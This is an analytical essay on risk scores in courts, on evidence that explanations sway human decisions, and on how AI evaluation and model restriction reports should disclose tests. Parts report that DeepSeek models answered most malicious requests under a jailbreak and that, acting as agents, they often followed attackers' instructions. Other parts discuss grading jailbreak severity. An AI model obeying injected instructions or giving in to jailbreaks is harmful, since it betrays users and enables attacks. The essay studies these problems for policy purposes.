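Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just above and below a risk-score cutoff, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Judges were 6 percentage points less likely to lock up nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for a lenient recommendation than those who barely missed it, and gave them sentences about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff got sentences 34% longer than those just below. Judges therefore paid attention to the scores, but diverted fewer than half of the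 nonviolent offenders whom the guidelines recommended for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for scoring with offenders who weren't, before and after the change, to see whether the policy reduced crime. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because judges incarcerated high scorers more and low scorers less. Reoffending should have fallen if the scores had helped judges identify dangerous offenders, but they found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

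Part of the reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants because they have long blamed young offenders less, whereas youth raises a person's risk score. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. If judges had followed every recommendation, the relative increase would have been 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research, including the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, overestimated how often judges predict badly, since some of the apparent errors may have been deliberate. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the scores would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young.

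A judge who wants to be lenient for this reason needs to know how much of the score comes from age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, argue that a judge who can't see the points for age or criminal history has no common scale for weighing other factors, such as a new drug treatment programme. This is a good argument for disclosing the weights, but it depends on judges making the adjustment sensibly, which the Virginia study did not test.

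Many judges also said in interviews that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Sex offenders' sentences became shorter overall after Virginia introduced the scores, even though the policy allowed only for longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient. If they are right, some judges valued the score as protection from criticism, whether or not they learned anything new about the offender from it.

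### Two randomised trials of a bail score

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool with nine published factors, in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout from the tool only when the number was even. The printout showed the scores, a recommendation about bail, and the age and criminal history they were based on.

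*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first year's cases, which covered 1,891 people. The judge released 705 of 943 people without cash bail when the score was absent, and 705 of 948 when it was present. The study found little sign of an overall effect, but there were hints that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men.

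Even if a similar number of people were released with the score, it could have improved the choice of whom to release. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) checked this with the same cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they couldn't observe what people given cash bail would have done without it. But because cases were randomly assigned to be decided with or without the score, the share of people who would behave well if released is about the same in both groups. So if more people in one group were released and behaved well, fewer people in that group must have been given cash bail unnecessarily. In Imai and colleagues' figures, released people with no new crime made up 52.4% of cases without the score and 53.1% with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

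The judge disagreed with the recommendation in about 30% of cases when not shown it and about 25% when shown it. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy. Following the recommendations automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mostly because it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the interim analysis covers only one judge. Another judge might have used the score better or worse.

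The final results removed some of the doubt about the small sample. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a summary for the county, reports that the score changed decisions modestly. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, court commissioners released 58% without cash bail when they did not have the score and 45% when they did. Yet 27% of all people in the group without scores were later accused of new crimes, compared with 28% in the group with scores. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

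*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests from a second trial, in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. These judges were harsher than the recommendations, whereas the Dane County judge had been more lenient. When the recommendation was release without cash bail, the Utah judges chose it about 20% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 28% of the time after seeing it. According to a calculation from the paper's tables, police rearrested roughly 16% of people within two years when judges had no scores and 17% when they did. That difference could easily be chance, and if so, showing judges the scores led them to release more people without a noticeable increase in crime. That would be a benefit even if the judges were no better at telling dangerous people from harmless ones.

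Neither trial isolates the effect of an explanation. In Dane County, commissioners saw either a score with its inputs or no score at all, so we can't tell whether a score without its inputs would have done worse. The trial does show that a published formula and a list of inputs are not enough to make a score useful. Danser and colleagues think the likely reasons are that the score didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people very well in Dane County and that bail did little to change people's behavior.

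They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested, or about 50 in 1,000, would misbehave if released on a promise to return but not if they had to pay cash bail. Even a perfect forecast of who would commit a crime could have helped commissioners prevent crime only among those 50.

Imai and colleagues focus on this problem in their paper on Utah. A risk score usually predicts what a person will do if nobody intervenes, so it gives the same high number to someone whom bail would deter and someone whom nothing would deter. It also can't identify people whom bail would make more likely to offend. They propose scores that account for what would happen under each possible decision. An evaluation of an AI model has the same gap if it leaves out marginal capability.

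### A test of the *Loomis* warnings

The Wisconsin Supreme Court expected its warnings about secrecy, group data and possible bias to make judges more careful with COMPAS scores. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who judged fifty real cases. The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend and their confidence in their answers, but not their decisions about whether to grant bail. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

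An estimate can change without changing the decision. Someone who refuses bail whenever the risk seems higher than 50% will refuse it at both 70% and 60%. But a judge who becomes slightly less worried can shorten a prison sentence by a few months. The warnings might therefore affect sentences, which were the subject of *Loomis*, more than they affected bail decisions here. Judges also have training and experience that jurors lack, which could make them either more receptive to a warning or more likely to ignore it.

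The experiment casts doubt on attempts to repair the warnings. Harvard Law Review's comment, *State v. Loomis*, criticised the court for telling judges to doubt the score without saying how much. Engel and Grgić-Hlača also tried plainer language and added information about how inaccurate machine predictions are, with essentially the same results. Adding a number to the warning may therefore do less than the court's critics hope. A judge also can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which scores are wrong. A warning about the case at hand, for example that one of this defendant's answers is in dispute, would give her something to investigate.

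### When explanations make bad advice more convincing

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants got predictions from a model. The models worked identically except that some used more inputs, and only some participants could see how their model reached its answer. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at guessing what it would predict, but no better at following its advice when doing so would have helped them.

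More surprisingly, people who could see inside the model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh thinks they had too much information. Someone busy following the arithmetic may not stop to ask whether the answer makes sense. This is evidence against assuming that a judge with the COMPAS weights would catch more errors, though it may not apply to a defence lawyer who spends an afternoon on one client's score, since the volunteers worked through a series of predictions.

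Explanations can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran experiments on three datasets with an AI system about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the system's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Earlier studies had found benefits from explanations, but only where the AI was more accurate than the people, so agreeing with it more often would improve their scores.

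Experiments with large language models give mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants saw a prediction alone or with explanations that varied in how persuasive they were. The explanations made participants rely more on the predictions but did not meaningfully improve their average accuracy or how well their confidence matched their results. Participants who saw persuasive explanations took longer, and fewer of them were more accurate than the AI. This matters for evaluation reports because an official who has already decided to restrict a model will naturally write the most convincing summary she can.

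*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is the most encouraging of these experiments. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. The results depended on what they saw besides the model's answer:

| What participants saw | Share of questions they got right |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 48.5% |
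| The answer and its predicted probability | 47.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| The answer and a language model's explanation | 72.5% |

On 100 questions, the model would give 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Participants who saw the language model's explanations accepted about 54 of the right answers and corrected 19 of the wrong ones. They did better than the model alone and caught more of its errors than participants in the other conditions, but they still missed more than half.

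One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument for an answer, whereas a list of COMPAS inputs doesn't let a judge check whether the defendant will commit a crime. But readers could presumably check the experts' explanations too, and those helped much less, so this can't be the whole reason. The sample also seems to have been small, since the reported statistics imply only 80 to 90 participants.

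Telling people how sure a system is doesn't reliably improve their decisions either. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on fact-checking with AI, cites earlier research which found that information about uncertainty helps people notice unreliable advice and depend on it less. In the LSAT experiment, however, people who saw probabilities did no better than people who saw only the answer. An evaluation report should still state its uncertainty, because a developer can't check a confidence claim that isn't written down. But officials won't necessarily make better decisions if they read "60%, with an interval of 31% to 83%" instead of just "60%".

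### Finding mistakes in COMPAS

Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner who lost a bid for parole after a mistake in his COMPAS data, could see the answers behind his score and knew that one was wrong. He didn't need help deciding how far to trust the score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who reported the case in 2017, wrote that he went before the parole board again with the same score because he could not persuade anyone to correct it. He therefore argued for parole despite the score instead of challenging it, and the board released him.

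Without knowing the secret weights, Rodríguez could prove that the mistake mattered only if someone reran the software with the disputed answer changed. The board could have ignored the mistake if his score stayed the same, but a drop from high to low would have given it a strong reason to reconsider. Northpointe would not have had to reveal any weights. The EU Court of Justice similarly suggested telling a customer how different data would have changed her credit result.

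Northpointe claims that every agency using its tools already has full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. If so, a prison could do this recalculation itself. Rudin and colleagues answer that the agency's access doesn't extend to the person being scored. Rodríguez knew about the mistake but could not recalculate his score, and the people who perhaps could had no personal reason to try.

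A formula can also contain mistakes that no prisoner could detect from his own form. For example, the equation in Northpointe's guide lowers the violence score by the same amount for each extra year of age. But Rudin and colleagues found that risk scores in data from Florida fell with age along a curve, not a straight line, which suggested that the software transforms age before weighting it. Northpointe replied that the guide is an informal description for practitioners, not a technical document.

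Either way, a defendant who got the five weights and put them into the printed equation would probably have calculated the wrong score. Disclosure has to include the formula the software actually uses, or a way to run it. Northpointe was trying to patent its model when Rudin and colleagues wrote, and a patent would have made the model public.

Rudin and colleagues also list simpler problems. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used a score meant for parole to decide on release before trial, and data errors may have given some people the wrong prediction. A defence lawyer could quickly notice the wrong score type if the report named the scale and its intended use. Outside researchers can find other problems if they have enough data. ProPublica's published data and code let Rudin and colleagues study COMPAS and find what they consider flaws in ProPublica's analysis of it.

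Cases like these show why the experiments on judges and volunteers can't settle whether people deserve reasons. A participant in an online experiment knows only what the researchers put on the screen, whereas Rodríguez knew his own history in prison. The same explanation could make a judge too trusting and still give a prisoner what he needs to prove the judge wrong. These cases don't show how often affected people find real mistakes, or how many of their complaints are wrong.

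### A study of officials reading AI evaluation reports

Most of this evidence concerns decisions about people, and the rest comes mainly from volunteers answering questions with an AI's help. An official who decides whether to restrict an AI model usually has more time for each case than a bail judge and may have specialists to advise her, but she has far fewer earlier cases to learn from. The court results are therefore only a rough guide to what she would do with a better report.

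A comparable study would need cases with a known right answer, and it is rarely possible to know what harm a withdrawn model would have done. Researchers could avoid this problem by writing the evaluation reports themselves. Some reports would support a restriction. Others would contain a planted fault, such as a test with the safeguards switched off, or a missing comparison with an older model that passed the same test. Because there are too few new models to randomise, as Dane County randomised arrests, the researchers would randomise the readers. Some officials would get only the score, some would also get general warnings, and some would get the full details of the test. The study could then measure:

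- how often officials restrict the model when the evidence supports it, and leave it alone when it doesn't
- how often they notice the planted fault
- whether they choose a milder measure, such as a better filter, when it would prevent most of the harm
- how long they take to decide

The same reports could go to engineers acting as the developer. The researchers would count how many faults the engineers found with each version and how many of their objections were wrong. Officials would then read the engineers' replies and decide again. A good procedure would lead officials to change their minds when the engineers were right and not otherwise. Measuring only how often officials change their minds would not show whether this happened, just as measuring only how often people agree with an AI does not show whether they agree with it when it is wrong.

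Such a study could not reproduce the pressure on a real official, who may expect more criticism for allowing a dangerous model than for withdrawing a harmless one, as the Virginia judges did with offenders. It could still help decide what a duty to give reasons should require. If the engineers found most of the planted faults and the officials found few, lengthening reports for the officials would achieve little. It would be better to send the details to the developer and require officials to answer its objections.

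## What evaluation reports disclose and what a restriction would need

Officials can send a developer the details of a test only if the evaluators recorded them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up one of the most specific lists of what to record. It covers fixed sets of test questions, called benchmarks, that measure whether an AI model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and wrote the list for model reports, which developers publish with new models. They think the list would be fairly easy to extend to hacking.

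### What STREAM requires

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

- **Threat relevance:** what harm the test concerns, which scores would indicate danger, and a sample question
- **Construction and marking:** how many questions there are, who wrote the answer key, and how closely the markers agreed
- **Elicitation:** which version the evaluators tested, which safeguards were on, and how they tried to get the model's best performance
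- **Performance:** the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- **Baseline:** how human experts did on the same test, or some other comparison
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, and what would have changed its mind

On each criterion, a report gets one point for full credit, half a point for meeting the minimum, and nothing otherwise. For safeguards, a report meets the minimum if it names the ones that were on and states whether the testers tried to get past them. For full credit, it must also describe how hard they tried, for example in hours. The grade covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for an honest account of a bad test.

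The criterion on dangerous scores matters most for restrictions. At a minimum, the developer must state whether its result is strong evidence that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability. For full credit, it must give the range of scores that would show either, justify that range, and state whether it chose it before or after the test.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary multiple-choice test on fixing laboratory experiments, in which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly can't give expert help in a laboratory, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier. But a score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model can give such help, so the developer would have to test further. A test can therefore be good at clearing harmless models without giving good reason to restrict the rest.

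Another criterion requires the developer to state what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered this in advance with the public or a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a developer that tells the British and American AI institutes beforehand that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points, and another is that attackers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.

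Fixing the conditions early stops a developer from raising a threshold after seeing a worrying score, and it would also stop an official from lowering one for a company she dislikes. However, STREAM gives full credit for disclosing when the developer chose its thresholds, even if it chose them afterwards. That rule is sensible for officials too, since they may have to respond to a danger nobody foresaw, but they should then have to disclose that they set the threshold after seeing the result.

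### What developers leave out

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had helped write STREAM, used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to grade three reports from that spring: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly for their unusual detail. Two graders usually assessed each test separately, and the companies could dispute the results before publication.

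Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven. No report included a sample question, a full account of how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or specific results that would have changed the conclusion. Coverage also varied by test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while Google DeepMind met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. The developers wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and their reporting may have improved since.

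One omission in OpenAI's report could have misled an official about marginal capability. The report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. It disclosed that OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single answer, but not how that might affect the comparison. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suspect that scores on the easier version had reached its ceiling, so it couldn't show the difference between the models.

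Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models could have the same weakness if the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were easy to find.

The public record as a whole is much thinner than these three reports. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a database of about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For each result, the database shows whether someone could rerun the test, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether other people's scores agree. The main gaps were:

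- For 96.5% of measurements, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing, usually the maximum length of the answers or the amount of randomness in them.
- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the expected documentation, equivalent to 3 of 28 items.
- For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result.

When a developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, developers reported none of the basic settings and outsiders reported 16.6%. In agentic benchmarks, the model carries out tasks with software tools, as it often does in tests of hacking ability. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

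When different organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those gaps are probably due to chance, because the 5% threshold doesn't depend on how many questions the test had. But an official who knows only one organisation's score can't tell whether another evaluator would have got a quite different score.

Information missing from the database may still have been published. Ghosh and colleagues had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, which must explain part of the low figure for documentation. An official could sometimes find the missing information in the original paper, but not on a leaderboard, where the score often appears alone.

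After policymakers said in interviews that they had little time for technical detail, Ghosh and colleagues chose to show the same record in two forms. Researchers see which settings are missing, while other readers see a plain-language sentence, for example that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. A government could likewise give the public a short page and the developer's engineers the full test record.

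### Details too dangerous to publish

Under STREAM, a developer can leave out hazardous details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute. The developer's report must confirm this and include a statement from the third party. The developer can also black out part of a document. McCaslin and colleagues show a sample question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps removed. Readers can still see how much technical detail a good answer needs, and they learn that the question is about average in difficulty for the test.

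The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, relies more on disclosure to the regulator. Before releasing a model that could pose a systemic risk, a developer that has signed the code must send a safety and security report to the European Commission's AI Office. The developer publishes a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

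National institutes have also begun to publish joint advice. The guidance from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada is part of a series from a network of government evaluators, with other posts from France, Singapore and the EU. It recommends that evaluators be open by default and decide what to withhold from each of three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as other governments may get sensitive material, and the developer may be told the vulnerabilities so that it can fix them. If the test questions are too dangerous to share, the evaluator can describe how it wrote and checked them and publish made-up examples.

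The Canadian guidance also recommends that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest. This matters for STREAM's third-party statements, because an institute that is independent of a developer may not be independent of the government restricting that developer's model. CAISI, for example, belongs to the US Commerce Department, so it could not be a neutral check on an order from that department. An outside laboratory acceptable to both sides, or another country's institute, would be more convincing. The evaluator should also state what it did, because repeating 20 attempts at an attack provides much better evidence than reading a summary of them.

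### Explaining a release and explaining a restriction

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for developers that publish evaluations alongside a model release. Under STREAM, a developer has to explain how its findings affected its own decisions, such as which filters to add, and how long its safety team had to consider the results. Under the EU code, a developer must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable and describe the conditions in which that justification would fail. Neither requires a developer to explain why it released the model instead of choosing a less drastic measure.

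An official who restricts a model has to explain why. She could have a perfect STREAM report showing that the model is dangerous and still not know whether a better filter would be enough, what users would lose, or when it would be safe to restore access. Testing the model's abilities more thoroughly won't settle these questions, because they are about the restriction.

STREAM mostly calls for comparing the model with human experts, and allows a comparison with another model only if there is a good reason not to test people. Comparing the model with experts helps to show what it can do but not its marginal capability, which an official also needs to know.

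But McCaslin and colleagues also give a reason not to rely only on comparisons with other models. If evaluators compare each model only with its predecessor, a series of small improvements can lead to a dangerous ability without any single release looking alarming. An official may reasonably decide that the overall level of ability has become too high, even if the latest model added little. She should then say so, and either restrict other models at the same level or explain why she is treating this one differently.

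Some of STREAM's criteria would need no change, such as the criterion that the developer mention notable disagreements about what the results mean. Anthropic says CAISI has a high opinion of Fable 5's safeguards. If CAISI already held that opinion on 12 June, a report that met this criterion would have mentioned it and explained why Lutnick acted anyway.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The Commerce Department has published detailed evaluations of models it was not ordering off the market. On 30 September 2025, CAISI released an assessment of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it compared with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Its main findings were:

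- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best.
- An American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.
- With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- When that DeepSeek model acted as an agent, it was 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's.
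- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

DeepSeek could have disputed these findings, because CAISI named the versions, the competitors and the results. Lutnick praised the report, yet less than nine months later he signed a letter against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that contained no results. An official has less time to write up an urgent finding, but Lutnick could have given a figure for Fable 5, like the 94% in CAISI's report, if the department had one.

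The evaluation also drew strong criticism, especially from Hartford in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He is not neutral, since he makes AI models with few restrictions and considers DeepSeek's open release a gift to science. His best objection is that some of the benchmarks are private, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. CAISI confirms that it built private benchmarks with universities and other agencies. Keeping them private may stop developers from training on the questions, but it also means readers have to trust the evaluator.

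Hartford's complaint that CAISI provided no method for comparing costs is less convincing. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the full report explains how CAISI paired the models and admits the limits of that approach. CAISI also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download, although Hartford claims it tested no other open models. A narrower version of his criticism still holds, because without results for models such as Llama and Mistral, a reader can't tell whether weak safeguards are a problem with DeepSeek or with open models in general.

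He also accuses the government of confusing DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with its downloadable models, which people can run on their own computers. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI tested downloaded copies. Its jailbreak results therefore apply to those copies and do not cover how the company handles data from its app. Restricting the app over data collection would require different evidence.

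Hartford's complaint about politics has some basis. Lutnick described the evaluation as comparing "American vs. adversary AI" and used it to argue that relying on foreign models is dangerous. A model that costs more or writes worse code may be a bad purchase, but that is not a security reason to restrict it. If DeepSeek's models are worse at hacking, they are also less useful to attackers. The hijacking result is more relevant to safety, but the danger is mainly to people who use the models as agents. That result might justify a warning or a ban in government offices without justifying a general ban.

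Evaluations also go out of date quickly. Tom's Hardware (2025) noted that in the same week DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2, which CAISI had not tested. When CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship, it warned that the scores were not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because it had added questions. An official who ignored this warning might think a new model was worse when only the test had changed.

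CAISI's later reports have a layout that would work well for a restriction, since the reader can see what the developer claims and where the official disagrees. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, CAISI quotes the developer's claims and then comments on them. It agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding. But Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, whereas CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on one of CAISI's own coding tests. The report also gives 95% confidence intervals.

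### Grading a jailbreak

When the danger comes from a jailbreak, an official has to judge the technique as well as the model. Anthropic began drafting a scale for rating jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies after the June dispute. The scale's four criteria are capability gain over existing tools, breadth of attacks, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Higher scores mean more danger. A technique scores high on ease of weaponization if it works on the first or second try, and high on discoverability if it is already widely known.

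Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while ease and discoverability describe how soon the technique could cause harm. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already being used to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. The 30 June proposal did not include weights for the criteria or a way to add them up.

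A single total would hide differences that should affect the response. Suppose evaluators score two hypothetical techniques from 0 to 5 on each criterion and add the scores:

| Criterion | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 5 |
| Breadth | 4 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** |

Anyone can find and use technique A, but it offers nothing that existing tools don't, so blocking it would hardly reduce the danger. Technique B gives attackers powerful new abilities, although few people know about it and it takes skill to use. An official might want to restrict access until the developer has fixed B, and leave A to an ordinary update. If she saw only the totals, she would treat the two techniques the same.

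The scores can also change without any change to the model. B's discoverability could rise from 2 to 5 overnight if someone posts it online, and its capability gain will fall as other models catch up. If a report gives the four scores separately, readers can see which developments to watch for.

The dispute over Amazon's report was largely about the first criterion, capability gain. Anthropic would presumably give the technique a low score, and Sacks a high one. The scale can't settle that disagreement, but both sides could use it to see which test to run. The developer shouldn't choose the scores alone, since a low score may keep its product from being restricted.

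### A model restriction report

The following one-page report is original to this text and combines these standards with the earlier arguments about restrictions. Heron 3, its developer and all the results are fictional. The agency's test measures how much the model helps real people, so it goes beyond the benchmarks that STREAM covers.

| Item | What the agency reports |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | The agency tested the version of Heron 3 released to the public on 4 March, with its standard filters on. Agency staff found a way past the filters in 30 hours and gave it to the testers. |
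| Restriction | For 30 days from 24 March, only customers whose identity the developer has verified may use Heron 3. |
| Harm | People with no hacking skills could take over a hospital's network and block access to patient records. The agency estimates a 20% chance that 30 days of open access would cause at least one extra attack of this kind. This is a judgement, not a measurement. |
| Threshold | The agency restricts a model if novices succeed at least 10 percentage points more often with it than with the best free alternative, even at the low end of the 95% confidence interval. It published this rule on 10 January, before the test. |
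| Test and uncertainty | 120 volunteers each had eight hours to take over a simulated hospital network. The agency randomly gave Heron 3 to 60 of them, and 27 succeeded (45%, with an interval of 33% to 58%). |
| Marginal capability | The other 60 used the best model that anyone can download, and 6 succeeded (10%, with an interval of 5% to 20%). The difference is 35 points, with an interval of 19 to 49. |
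| Contrary evidence | In the developer's own test, only 8 of 50 novices succeeded with Heron 3, but they had two hours instead of eight. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so real attacks would probably fail more often. |
| Why a milder measure fails | The developer's new filter blocked the original technique in 49 of 50 attempts, but blocked reworded versions in only 21 of 50. |
| What the agency withholds, and who has seen it | The public version omits the wording of the technique. The developer has it, along with records of all 120 attempts. An independent laboratory has repeated 20 attempts and signed a statement that this summary is accurate. |
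| What would lift the restriction | The restriction ends as soon as a new filter blocks at least 95 of 100 fresh attacks that the laboratory writes. Otherwise it ends after 30 days, unless the agency publishes new evidence for extending it. |

The agency chose a 10-point threshold, but another agency could reasonably pick 5 or 20. By publishing the threshold in advance, the agency lets developers argue about it before the test. It also reports the test result separately from its estimate of the danger, so a reader can accept the 45% and still doubt the 20%.

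Officials could fill in a form like this with empty phrases, such as "milder measures would be insufficient". McCaslin and colleagues had the same worry about STREAM and replaced vague questions with specific ones. For example, an evaluator can ask whether anyone independently checked a test's answer key, rather than how the developer made the test. For a restriction, the official should have to name the milder measure she considered and give the evidence that it would fail.

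Now suppose that the agency has done the same work but publishes only this:

> The agency tested Heron 3 and rated it HIGH risk for cyber misuse (78 out of 100). From 24 March until further notice, only customers whose identity the developer has verified may use it.

The developer doesn't know what the 78 measures or what score would have been acceptable. It can't tell whether the agency tested the current version or left the filters on. It could submit its own finding that 8 of 50 novices succeeded, but it wouldn't know that the agency had given its testers four times as long. It can't argue that other models would score the same, offer a fix for a weakness nobody has described, or work out how to get the restriction lifted. It would have to guess at the case against it, as Anthropic did in June.

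The full report lets the developer find a mistake that could reverse the decision. For example, the developer's engineers might read the test records and notice that only the volunteers with Heron 3 had software tools. If the agency then gave the same tools to the volunteers with the downloadable model and repeated their half of the test, 20 of 60 might succeed instead of 6. Heron 3's success rate would still be 45%, but its advantage would shrink from 35 points to about 12, with an interval from 6 points worse to 28 points better, and it would no longer meet the agency's threshold. Someone who had seen only the figure of 78 would have had no reason to ask whether both groups had the same tools.

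An agency that has to act overnight can't recruit 120 volunteers first, but it could still name the version, describe what its staff saw the model do, state the harm it fears, and say that it hasn't yet compared the model with anything else. The developer could start checking those claims the next morning while the agency ran the comparison.
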